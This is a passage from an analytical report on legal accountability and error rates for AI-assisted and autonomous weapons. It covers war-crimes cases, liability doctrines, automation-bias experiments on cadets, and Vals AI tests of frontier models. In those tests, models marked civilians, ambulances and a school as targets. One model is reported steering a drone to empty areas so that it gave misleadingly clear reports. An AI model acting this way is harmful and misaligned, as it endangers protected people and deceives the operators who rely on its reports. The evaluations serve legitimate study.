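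Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general, commanded the shelling of Knin and other Serb-held towns in August 1995. Knin also contained military targets, and his artillery was far more accurate than the Orkan. The trial judges therefore looked at where the shells had landed. They treated any impact within 200 metres of a military target as a shot that might have been aimed at it, and impacts farther away as evidence that the gunners had fired at the town itself. In 2011 they sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison.

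All five appeal judges agreed in 2012 that the 200-metre standard was an error. No evidence at trial had suggested that figure. The trial judges had heard that wind, air temperature and the speed of the shell all affect accuracy, but they made no findings about them and applied one radius to every town, although the guns stood at different distances. A majority of three acquitted Gotovina without proposing a better figure. The two dissenters thought that other evidence, including his order to put the towns under artillery fire, could still support a conviction.

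Taken together, the rulings mean that a wide range of inaccuracy tends to help a defendant. If a weapon is so inaccurate that nobody could aim it, firing it into a city is strong evidence of a crime. If it is very accurate, a shell that lands in a residential street needs explaining. Between these extremes, the larger the plausible error, the more stray shells a gunner aiming at lawful targets could have fired. Nasu (2025) notes that civilian casualties alone do not establish that anyone targeted civilians.

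To judge an attack that used recognition software, a court would need to know the software's false positive rate in similar conditions. After Gotovina, judges can't rely on a round number. Usually only the military that used the weapon could have measured the rate, and if it didn't, a prosecutor has little evidence to use.

### The user who does not inquire

Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues that criminal law can reward users of autonomous weapons for avoiding knowledge of the danger their weapons pose to civilians. *I Plead Ignorance* (2026) argues that modern AI is unpredictable and often unintuitive, which gives its users more opportunities to remain unaware of that danger. Kwik illustrates this with targeting scenarios, then models how a user's *mens rea*, the state of mind that a crime requires, changes over time. In the model, the user receives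 notice that the weapon has already harmed civilians, and either investigates or doesn't. Kwik concludes that a user can remain ignorant even after receiving this notice.

In a hypothetical case, a commander sends out a weapon that attacks armoured vehicles, and it destroys a farm lorry carrying irrigation pipes. Nobody had reason to expect this, so at this stage the commander has committed no crime. A report then arrives that people died. Technicians could examine the weapon's records and might find that, in low evening light, the software mistakes long pipes for gun barrels.

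| After the first incident, the commander | What the commander then knows | If the weapon kills civilians again |
|---|---|---|
| Inquires, finds the defect and carries on | The weapon is likely to attack such lorries in the evening | Prosecutors have good evidence of knowledge |
| Inquires, finds the defect and stops evening attacks | The same | Prosecution is unlikely, but the commander has given up some attacks |
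| Inquires and finds no cause | The weapon made one unexplained mistake | Prosecution is unlikely, and the file shows care |
| Does not inquire | The weapon made one unexplained mistake | Prosecution is unlikely, and the commander has given up nothing |

A commander who worries only about prosecution and wants to keep using a weapon is best off not checking it for defects. A check that finds nothing adds little legal protection. If it finds a defect, the commander must either limit the weapon's use or risk prosecution. Yet the law of war requires precautions that include monitoring weapons and reviewing attacks afterwards. Kwik calls this a perverse incentive, because users can reduce their exposure to prosecution by neglecting these duties.

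Older weapons offer less room for this excuse. If a gun fires to the left, its crew can expect the next shell to go left too. But a user who sees a recognition program make one strange error may have almost no idea where the next will occur. Repetition should still weaken the excuse. A commander who has heard of ten burnt-out pipe lorries can't plausibly be surprised by another, although a unit that never follows up reports may not learn about the first ten.

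The hypothetical commander also doesn't consider that repairing the defect would save munitions, which is a good reason to investigate. A military that wants effective weapons should therefore want the investigation even if the commander doesn't. The incentive Kwik describes is strongest when the person who decides whether to investigate bears the legal risk and someone else gets the improved weapon.

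Kwik ends by recommending ways to correct the incentive. A correction can work only if it changes what happens after the user receives notice. A state could punish the failure to inquire in its own right, or it could take the decision to inquire away from the user by requiring an independent review after every credible report of civilian harm. Gerald Mako's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (Lieber Institute, 2026) proposes mandatory logging, which would let investigators reconstruct what a system did, but the logs would help only if someone were required to read them.

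The Asser Institute's *[New publication] ‘Iterative assessment’* introduces Kwik's research on what he calls "iterative assessment". Kwik accepts that some failures are unforeseeable at first, even after rigorous review and careful deployment, but he disputes the habit of dismissing unintended deaths as unavoidable accidents of war.

### Rules that might punish ignorance

How far ignorance protects a commander depends on what a prosecutor has to prove. Massingham and McKenzie explain that under the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, the accused must generally have intended the prohibited result or known that it was virtually certain. Recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, isn't enough.

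The standard of virtual certainty is hard to apply to a weapon that makes mistakes at a steady rate. If one attack in 20 hits the wrong object, a commander can be 95 per cent confident that any given attack will hit the right one, but the chance of 100 attacks without a mistake is about 0.6 per cent. The commander is practically certain that at least one attack will go wrong, but not that any particular one will. The Rome Statute defines the crime as intentionally directing attacks against civilians, which favours judging each attack separately and so helps the defence.

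The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient for some war crimes, including Galić's. *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (Cox 2021) disputes the claim that such judgments make recklessness sufficient for war crimes in general. Where a court accepts recklessness, Kwik's commander is more exposed to conviction, because the first report is evidence that he knew of a risk. The prosecutor would still have to prove that he knew the risk was serious, which is easier if there has been an inquiry.

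In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, Coco (2026) imagines a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for combatants before. Under pressure for results, the general dismisses concerns about false positives and uses the weapon in a city, where it destroys a school and kills dozens of children and teachers. This looks like a clear case of recklessness but much less clearly one of intent, since the general may have hoped, and even expected, that the weapon would hit enemy fighters.

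Coco reports one argument that a commander can be found to have known civilians would be harmed without having wanted to kill them. If a system trained in one environment is sent to another where it predictably fails, the commander may know that harm will follow in the ordinary course of events. This argument works only if someone has established that the failure is predictable. The overconfident Air Force targeting program would meet that condition only after testers had tried it with an unfamiliar sensor.

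Prosecutors could also charge people other than the commander who jointly committed, instigated or assisted a crime. But Coco points out that each charge requires some guilty state of mind, and knowledge may be scattered among programmers, companies, officers and politicians. An engineer may know that the software fails in evening light without knowing where the army will use it, and the commander who decides where to send it may never have heard of the problem. Neither would then know the full risk, even if neither had deliberately avoided learning about it.

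Many legal systems have a doctrine, known as wilful blindness, for people who deliberately avoid the truth. American courts generally treat defendants as knowing a fact if they believed it highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Simons (2022) defends some version of this doctrine in ordinary criminal law. It would cover a commander who strongly suspected that the next lorry would be a farmer's and ordered the technicians not to look. It wouldn't obviously cover one who thought the chance of another mistake was one in 20, because that isn't a high probability. The Rome Statute doesn't mention wilful blindness, so a prosecutor would also have to persuade the judges to accept it as a form of knowledge.

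Command responsibility comes closest to closing the gap. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders can be liable for crimes by their forces if they should have known of them and failed to take reasonable steps. The Yugoslavia tribunal was more lenient about ignorance. Its appeal judges held in the Čelebići prison camp case in 2001 that a superior isn't liable merely for neglecting to acquire information. But in the 2008 appeal of Pavle Strugar, a general whose forces had shelled Dubrovnik, they held that a superior has sufficient notice if the information received is alarming enough to justify further inquiry. A commander who hears that a platoon has killed villagers therefore can't avoid liability by not inquiring further.

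These rules are hard to apply to autonomous weapons because they concern crimes by subordinates, and a weapon can't commit a crime. A soldier who launched it with no idea what it would attack may not have committed one either. In that case, there is no crime that the commander failed to prevent. Mako treats command responsibility as a key remedy and argues that deploying a system with foreseeable, serious defects can make a commander liable. But he also says that the doctrine fails for autonomous weapons because legislators designed it for human hierarchies. To apply it as he hopes, courts would have to extend it to machines or treat the deployment itself as the crime.

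States are, in principle, easier to hold responsible than individuals. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces, without proof that a particular officer had a guilty mind. Mako doubts that victims can readily attribute an unpredictable machine's actions to a state, but that seems too pessimistic when the state's own soldiers switched the machine on. A more serious obstacle is that a reasonable mistake may not violate the rule of distinction, which would leave no breach for the state to answer for. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, approaches AI-enabled attacks through state responsibility, which depends on whether the attack broke the rule instead of what one person knew.

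In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) expects autonomous weapons to cause disasters that no human intended or recklessly risked, such as a naval system sinking a cruise ship. She thinks nobody should go to prison for such an event, but she wants states to pay for these "war torts", which she defines as serious violations of humanitarian law that give rise to state responsibility. She argues for strict liability, under which a state would be liable even if it was not at fault. Her model is the growth of accident law after the Industrial Revolution, when machines began injuring large numbers of strangers.

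Strict liability would remove the legal reward for not knowing, since the state would owe the same sum whether or not the commander had inquired. It would also raise the threshold by increasing the cost of a wrong strike in the threshold formula. But victims would still have to show that an attack took place and whose weapon carried it out, so a state would still have a reason to keep few records or keep them secret. Mako adds that state immunity often blocks such claims and that classified designs and training data can make evidence nearly impossible to obtain. Crootof herself observes that states have shown little interest in creating effective liability of this kind. Ten years later, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, still called for rules that reach beyond individual human intent.

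### Human error as the yardstick

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law who advised the International Criminal Court's prosecutor on war crimes, thinks critics exaggerate the problem. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) argues that they compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and never acts out of anger, while real soldiers are tired, frightened and prone to bias. Heller thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers ever have. He also argues that because a soldier who kills a civilian by honest mistake commits no war crime, a machine's mistakes matter for accountability only if they leave a larger gap in it than soldiers' mistakes already do.

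Marta Bo, a researcher in international criminal law at the Asser Institute, rejects the comparison between humans and autonomous weapons. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, points out that armed forces mostly use people and machines together. A program proposes a target, an officer with little time approves it, and a guidance system carries out the attack. If the strike is wrong, it may be impossible to tell whether the error was human or mechanical. States haven't agreed on how accurate an autonomous weapon must be or how many errors are tolerable. Bo doesn't accept that the existing accountability gap is inevitable, and wants the law to address errors that people and machines make together.

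Heller is right that an error rate means little without a benchmark. If soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly shoot at one car in 50, a system that wrongly shoots at one in 200 would save lives, and banning it because it makes mistakes would be perverse. Bo's objection shows that a useful trial would compare a unit that has the system with a similar unit that doesn't, rather than comparing the system with soldiers. Both units would work under the same conditions, and the trial would count everyone wrongly attacked. It would also have to count attacks, because a system with a quarter of the soldiers' error rate kills more people by mistake if it makes ten times as many attacks.

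On accountability, Heller's comparison works best for a single mistake. After a soldier shoots the wrong person, an officer can question him, retrain him or take away his rifle, and the next soldier won't necessarily repeat the error. Copies of one program may all share its defect, and an officer can't question any of them about what it detected. Kwik's argument is about what happens after the first mistake, so it could hold even if machines made fewer first mistakes than people.

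### Whether anyone acts on the incentive

In Kwik's model, a rational user who fears prosecution and cares about little else has reason not to inquire. The model cannot show whether real officers behave this way, and most of the available evidence concerns people who fired the weapons themselves.

Some of the evidence fits the model. Whetham, in a report for the official inquiry into Australian special forces in Afghanistan, describes the effective covering up of, or wilful blindness to, war crimes by some soldiers. He blames this partly on inappropriate measures of success imposed from above and a lack of oversight. Airwars reports that Britain's systems for tracking and investigating civilian casualties have fallen into disuse. That leaves commanders knowing less, but the finding doesn't show that anyone let the systems lapse to avoid prosecution. Tight budgets or a lack of interest could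 have had the same effect.

The US military investigated the 2015 US bombing of a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and disciplined 16 service members, but concluded that nobody had committed a war crime, according to *Mistakes in War* (2024). If that outcome is typical, officers have less reason to fear that an inquiry will lead to criminal prosecution than Kwik's model assumes. The risk of discipline or a damaged career could still discourage them from asking questions.

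Criminal law also gives people no reason to stay ignorant if no court can try them. Slugger O'Toole's *Why a treaty on ‘killer robots’ would not stop ‘human safaris’* (2026) describes Russian drone operators in Kherson who pursue civilians while watching them on a live video feed. One target, a market trader, held up a handful of garlic to show the camera that he sold vegetables, and the drone exploded anyway. Russian units routinely publish their footage of such attacks.

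## Experiments on operators and on AI models

The drone operators in Kherson could see whom they were attacking, but someone who approves strikes proposed by software may see only a name, a score and a few lines of supporting data. A commander who loosens the strike threshold may be counting on that person to remove names that don't belong to fighters. In the earlier example of a million inhabitants, the looser setting produced a list on which 39 per cent of the names belonged to fighters. If reviewers kept all the fighters and removed four in five of the others, fighters would make up 76 per cent of the remaining names. If they removed only one in five, the figure would be 44 per cent. A commander who expects the first result and gets the second may have set the threshold too low even for the military's own purposes.

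Most experiments on such reviewers look for automation bias or its opposite, algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's output despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) illustrates that aversion can also kill people with the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

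### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants used a short list of identifying features to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback. In each of the ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and some of the features were partly or completely hidden in the picture.

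In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their minds. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. They randomly varied these descriptions and whether the recommendation was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the chance of a change after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for people with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for people with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions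 about AI correctly, so the estimate for experts is uncertain.

Telling participants that the adviser had been extensively tested raised the rate of changed answers by less than two percentage points, whether the adviser was a machine or a person.

Changing an answer may have been reasonable. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and tossing a coin would get 2.5. Someone who is more or less guessing does well to defer to an adviser with a good record. The curve therefore shows who relies on a machine most, but not necessarily who relies on it too much. Still, a little background in AI was associated with more reliance, which gives militaries a reason to doubt that a short introduction to AI will make operators more careful.

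### Cadets given wrong advice

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To isolate automation bias, they analyzed only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's recommendation against the guide.

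Cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 per cent of these rounds (20 of 516), and the young civilians in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). The totals appear to include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could be misled. When the researchers analysed only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, the estimates were about twice as high, at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, don't overlap.

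Military education may explain the gap, but the two groups differed in other ways. The cadets had been admitted to a selective American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and had answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI chatbots. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right against the civilians' 52 per cent. The statistical adjustment for skill relies on five practice rounds per person, a rough measure. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't definitively attribute the gap to military training.

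The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they were told the adviser was well tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they were told it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the label was uninformative within the experiment, because the researchers made both advisers wrong equally often. The result shows that cadets give weight to claims about testing, which would help them if the claims were true but mislead them about a product like the overconfident Air Force targeting program.

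The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and concludes that algorithm aversion is far more common than automation bias. These figures seem too high, because only about half the recommendations were correct, and cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten of the correct ones. The count seems to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer was already right. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the machine. We therefore can't use the figures to estimate how many real targets a sceptical reviewer would reject.

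A larger difficulty is that participants committed to an answer about the aircraft before learning what the machine recommended, whereas a target-suggestion system gives its recommendation first. The experiments measure how readily people abandon their own judgment. In a busy targeting cell, the greater danger may be that an officer who opens a file that already labels someone a probable fighter never forms an independent judgment.

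Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, consider a tool that acts before the soldier has judged the scene. It is an object detector linked to a camera, which could quickly bring weapons, camouflage or military vehicles to the soldier's attention. Such a tool might spare a farmer whose spade looks like a rifle. But if it draws a box around a real rifle, the soldier may look at the rifle and miss that its owner is raising his hands. A fair trial would need to include both kinds of scene.

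The experimental adviser was also wrong half the time, which made it far worse than any system a military would knowingly buy. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. In a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at monitoring than people with none, missing events that the aid failed to point out. The aircraft experiments couldn't detect such omissions because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

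Operator complacency offsets part of the benefit of more accurate software, but it would offset all of it only in an extreme case. Suppose one system is wrong ten times in 100 and its wary operators catch half the errors, while another is wrong once in 100 and its complacent operators catch one error in ten. The first lets through five errors per 100 suggestions and the second fewer than one. A commander creates a problem by loosening the more accurate system's threshold and assuming that its operators will become more watchful.

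Automation bias is different from obedience. An analyst who approves every name above a certain score because standing orders require it isn't biased. Kahn and colleagues write that when procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the failure lies with the senior officers who wrote them. An experiment on individual cadets can't show whether senior officers would write such procedures.

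### What officers say they would trust

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has studied more senior people, mostly by asking for their opinions. He mainly uses conjoint experiments, in which respondents read descriptions of imaginary systems and say how much they would trust each one. Features such as whether the system is lethal and who oversees it vary randomly and independently, so the researcher can estimate how much each one raises or lowers trust.

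*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports an October 2023 experiment with officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges. It tested their trust in AI used for strategic deliberations during a crisis, not for choosing targets. Their trust depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations together. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024) covers AI on the battlefield, in a hypothetical war against an adversary nearly as strong as the United States. Service members generally questioned the merits of teaming up with machines. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they believed it to be, and regulatory oversight. According to Lushenko's article for the Modern War Institute, the experiment varied nine attributes, including how the technology was used, for what outcomes and with what oversight.

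Higher Education Whisperer (2024), a blog whose author attended a talk by Lushenko, reports that American military personnel were most comfortable with non-lethal AI but would trust lethal AI more if it protected their own troops. This summary is second-hand, but the result is what we would expect from the threshold formula, since saving soldiers raises the value of hitting a real target.

Knowing that an officer prefers to protect their own side doesn't tell us how many civilians they would endanger to do so. An experimenter could find out by asking how certain the officer would need to be of a target before striking. Ignoring the cost of the munition, an officer who would strike at 80 per cent certainty but no lower treats a wrong strike as four times as bad as a hit is good, while one who would strike at 50 per cent treats them as equal. Asking again with the officer's own troops under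 fire would show how far the threshold drops. The answers would reflect both conscience and military self-interest, and separating the two would take further questions, for example about strikes that nobody would ever discover.

In another article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warns that officers may approve systems they don't trust. Horowitz's argument that commanders will avoid unreliable autonomous weapons depends on distrust leading to refusal. That safeguard is weaker if officers can approve weapons they distrust. However, approving a weapon in a questionnaire has no consequences, and the same officer might be unwilling to launch one over a friendly platoon.

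In the West Point study, slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, whereas among civilians agreement led by 27 percentage points. The cadets also followed wrong advice less often. But once the researchers accounted for whether a participant was a cadet or a civilian, beliefs about AI did not significantly predict who followed the wrong advice. Since opinions predicted behaviour so poorly in a twelve-minute online exercise, they are unlikely to predict it well in war.

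### AI models asked to find targets

General-purpose AI models can now do some of the searching themselves. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov tested whether leading models would refuse to play a part in an autonomous weapons system, and the models mostly did not refuse. Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, published the results on 17 November 2026 as *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*.

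The drone tests used a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, built as a 3D computer scene with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. The models were shown frames from almost 200 viewpoints, imitating the cameras of kamikaze, bomber and observer drones, and asked to mark targets. They often marked civilians and ambulances. They also marked soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated, whom the law of war also protects. In one scene, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 drew boxes around 14 civilians.

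Another test used real satellite images of the school in Minab and the military compound beside it. Each model tried 32 times to identify military objectives. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian news report on the study, notes that the images dated from 2024 and 2025, long after a wall had separated the school from the compound, and that one showed children in a playground.

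The table gives results for six of the 14 models when the researchers made a plain request. The figures come from Vals AI, as NDTV and Albeu report them.

| Model | Developer | Drone responses that marked at least one target | Minab responses that marked the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 79% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 78% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 71% | 69% |
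| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 36% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 6% | 0% |

The drone column measures how often a model went along with the request, and a response counts whether the model marked a tank or a medic. A model with perfect judgment and no objection to the work could therefore score close to 100 per cent. Vals AI states that it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy or compliance with the law of armed conflict. A headline such as NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* is true of many individual images, but the tests don't provide a false positive rate that could be used in the threshold formula.

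The school column comes closer to measuring error, since the school was not a lawful target. Opus 5.5 marked it in 22 of 32 attempts. All 32 concerned the same place, so the result doesn't show how often the model would mark schools in general. A score of zero also wouldn't prove that a model is safe, because a model that marked the school one time in 11 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of never marking it in 32 attempts.

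Refusals may also explain some of the zeros. Under a different prompt that made refusals rarer, three OpenAI models marked the school in 9, 11 and 13 of their 32 attempts. A model can spare a school because it recognizes it as a school or because it refuses to pick targets. If a military obtained a version that refused less often, only recognition would still protect the school. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon has access to government versions of some models, which the researchers could not test.

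### A correct answer followed by a strike

In the remaining test, the models only had to report whether any people were visible in images from an observer drone, not pick targets. Each time a model reported people, the next image showed the same place after a strike, with craters, scorched ground and people lying motionless. According to Albeu, GPT-6 Astra stopped cooperating in the seventh round, GPT-6.1 Sol in the ninth and Opus 5.5 in the eighteenth, while five other models continued to the end.

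When a model reported a person in these images, it was usually right. The harm came from the rule that every detection triggered a strike, regardless of who the person was. A model that detected people more reliably would have caused more civilian deaths in the simulation, because it would have missed fewer civilians.

The models that stopped would create a different problem for a military user. An army can't plan around a component that may quit after seven reports or after eighteen, even if a person might have good reasons to stop and most people would probably want a machine to stop too. Albeu recounts stranger behavior from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. In a version of the test in which it also chose where the drone flew next, it steered the drone to empty places where there was nobody to report. An operator would have seen a series of true reports that the ground was clear, and might have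 concluded that the whole area was. For a military, that would be a false negative that it could easily mistake for a successful search.

The models' behaviour also changed sharply between versions. Claude Opus 4.5, which dates from November 2025, picked out a target in satellite images only 6 per cent of the time, according to NDTV, while Opus 5.5 did so 92 per cent of the time. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok models fell from 44 to 13 per cent. The Vals researchers link the change in Claude to Anthropic's January 2026 revision of its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The revision removed an earlier emphasis on peacefulness. That explanation is plausible, but the timing alone can't establish the cause, because the two models must differ in many other ways. An armed force that built a targeting tool on a commercial model could find that a routine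 update had made it far more or far less likely to mark targets, without any officer having decided on the change.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the examples clearly broke the company's rules, that more safeguards were coming, and that the tests assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence in a real operation. The last point is fair, and Vals AI says much the same. It did not try to establish how effective the models would be inside a deployed weapon. The tests also left out legal review and human oversight, and they had no human benchmark. Trained analysts given only the same pictures of Minab and the same instructions might also have marked the school. If they did so in 5 per cent of attempts, Opus 5.5's result would look very poor, but a rate of 60 per cent would suggest that the images caused most of the error.

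Large models are currently too slow to steer an attacking drone, and a drone can carry only limited computing power. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that the researchers see a more immediate risk in using large models to label combat video in bulk, because developers could use the labelled video to train smaller programs that fit on a drone. Those programs would learn the large model's mistakes, and a test that used the same labels would count an attack on a mislabelled ambulance as correct.

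### Examining models on the law of war

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests language models on military legal and ethical rules, intended for defence uses that need reliable and lawful advice. Such a benchmark can identify a model that doesn't know the rules, but it can't show that a model which knows them will apply them to a blurred picture. For example, a model may correctly explain that medics are protected but fail to notice the red cross on a sleeve.

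*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested language models' decisions rather than their knowledge. The models acted as agents in multi-turn simulated conflicts, and Drinkall scored their targeting on four measures. The Civilian Target Rate tracks how often a model selected civilian targets, and a second measure tracks the selection of dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and the military, such as some bridges and power stations. The other two record the average and highest number of simulated non-combatant casualties that a model would accept.

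Recording the highest number of expected civilian deaths as well as the average is a sensible precaution. If nine strikes are expected to kill no civilians and a tenth is expected to kill 50, the average is only five. A commander who saw only the average might think the model was cautious.

These measures come closer than the Vals tests to showing what a system will tolerate, but they need careful interpretation because an agent can select a civilian target for different reasons. It may fail to recognize that a building is a clinic, which better data would help correct. Or it may have the right information and select the clinic anyway because the simulation rewards winning. Better recognition would not fix that, and might help the agent find more clinics. One of the three models Drinkall tested, GPT-4o, is also several generations older than those in the Vals tests.

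*Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that testers should examine the model together with its data and interface, the operators, the command structure and how quickly outputs become decisions. A model that does acceptably on a fixed set of questions may do much worse in a cell that has to process thousands of outputs under pressure. On this view, the experiments on people and the tests on models each cover half of the problem, because the cadets worked with an invented adviser and nobody reviewed the models' outputs.

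Testing officers and AI models together would be expensive. If a system is wrong once in 100 suggestions, researchers who want to watch officers deal with 50 of its errors would need 5,000 suggestions. At ten suggestions per officer, that would take 500 officers, more than twice the number of cadets in the West Point study. Researchers could save money by planting more errors, but people watch an unreliable machine more closely, so the officers would probably catch a larger share of the errors than they would in service.

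## Error rates accepted in earlier weapons and campaigns

Testing officers and AI models together would take thousands of suggestions, but people have already counted the errors of some older weapons. Deminers find the mines and bomblets that armies leave behind, and air-defence crews who shoot down a friendly aircraft usually learn of it soon. These records show what armed forces chose when reducing errors would have meant giving something up.

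### Mines

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty (reprinted by the National Academies) defines an antipersonnel mine as one designed to be exploded by the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". The person who lays the mine does not later choose whom it kills. Its sensor usually detects little more than pressure or a pull on a wire, so fighters and non-fighters alike set it off. In the formula for the share of correct identifications, h and f are therefore both 1, and the share equals b, the proportion of fighters among the people who pass.

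Nearly all the victims of a minefield may be enemy soldiers during an assault across an empty field, but almost none will be once the armies have gone and farmers have come back, even though the mines are the same. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, as civilians went home after the fall of the Assad government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Worldwide, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines recorded 6,929 people killed or injured that year, 84 per cent of them civilians. The count includes victims of other unexploded weapons. Soldiers' true share is probably higher than the remaining 16 per cent, because armies at war often keep their losses secret.

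Armies accept mines that can't tell soldiers from civilians because much of a minefield's value comes from its effect on enemies who never enter it. The Department of War (2025) argues in a memorandum that mines delay attackers and channel them into zones where American forces can concentrate their fire, using fewer troops and munitions. A mine that could recognize civilians would cost more but add little for the army that laid it, because enemy commanders would avoid the minefield either way. The same would be true of armed drones that guard a strip of land by frightening soldiers away from it.

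Mines have become more attractive to states near Russia. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the Mine Ban Treaty, which still binds 162 countries. Brussels Signal (2025) gives the exit dates as 27 December 2025 for Lithuania, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland.

In a joint statement in March 2025, the Baltic and Polish defence ministers cited the growing military threat and argued for leaving the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Treaty to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Poland's Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*, 2025). Militarnyi's *Baltic Defense Ministers Support Their Countries’ Withdrawal from Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Treaty* summarizes an argument that mines are an effective and fairly cheap way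 to disrupt enemy infantry.

Estonia is an exception. Its defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said that its military saw no need for the mines but that the region should decide in solidarity (Euronews, 2025). A state may thus give up a restriction for its neighbours' sake even when its own army doesn't want the weapon.

Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Ukraine, which is still a member of the Mine Ban Treaty, announced in July 2025 that it would suspend the treaty during its war with Russia. Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful and reports that Ukraine has made and used new antipersonnel mines, including types that drones deliver.

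### Limits on how long a mine lasts

States outside the Mine Ban Treaty may still be bound by Amended Protocol II, the CCW's 1996 agreement on mines. UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II* explains that mines delivered by aircraft, artillery or missiles must have self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms. For antipersonnel mines, the protocol's technical annex allows at most 10 per cent of activated mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 to still work as a mine after 120 days. Of 100,000 activated mines, up to 10,000 could fail to self-destruct in time, and self-deactivation would then have to disable at least 9,900 of them.

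Both numbers limit how many mines stay active past a set period, and neither measures whether a mine can recognize its target. For its first 30 days, a mine that meets the standard will kill a child as readily as a soldier. A manufacturer can show compliance by laying mines on a test range and counting the ones that remain active. The Washington Times (2020) reported that Pentagon officials cited a six in a million chance that an American antipersonnel mine would still be active after its set period, which is about 170 times lower than one in 1,000.

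A timer works much the same in war as on a test range, but the rate at which software mistakes farmers for fighters changes with the terrain, the season and the enemy's tactics. That makes a limit on the error rate harder to write and check, and the UN draft on autonomous weapons doesn't contain one. States could more easily borrow the idea of a time limit. A drone that shuts down after 30 minutes may be no better at recognizing targets than one that searches all day, but it encounters fewer people it could mistake for targets.

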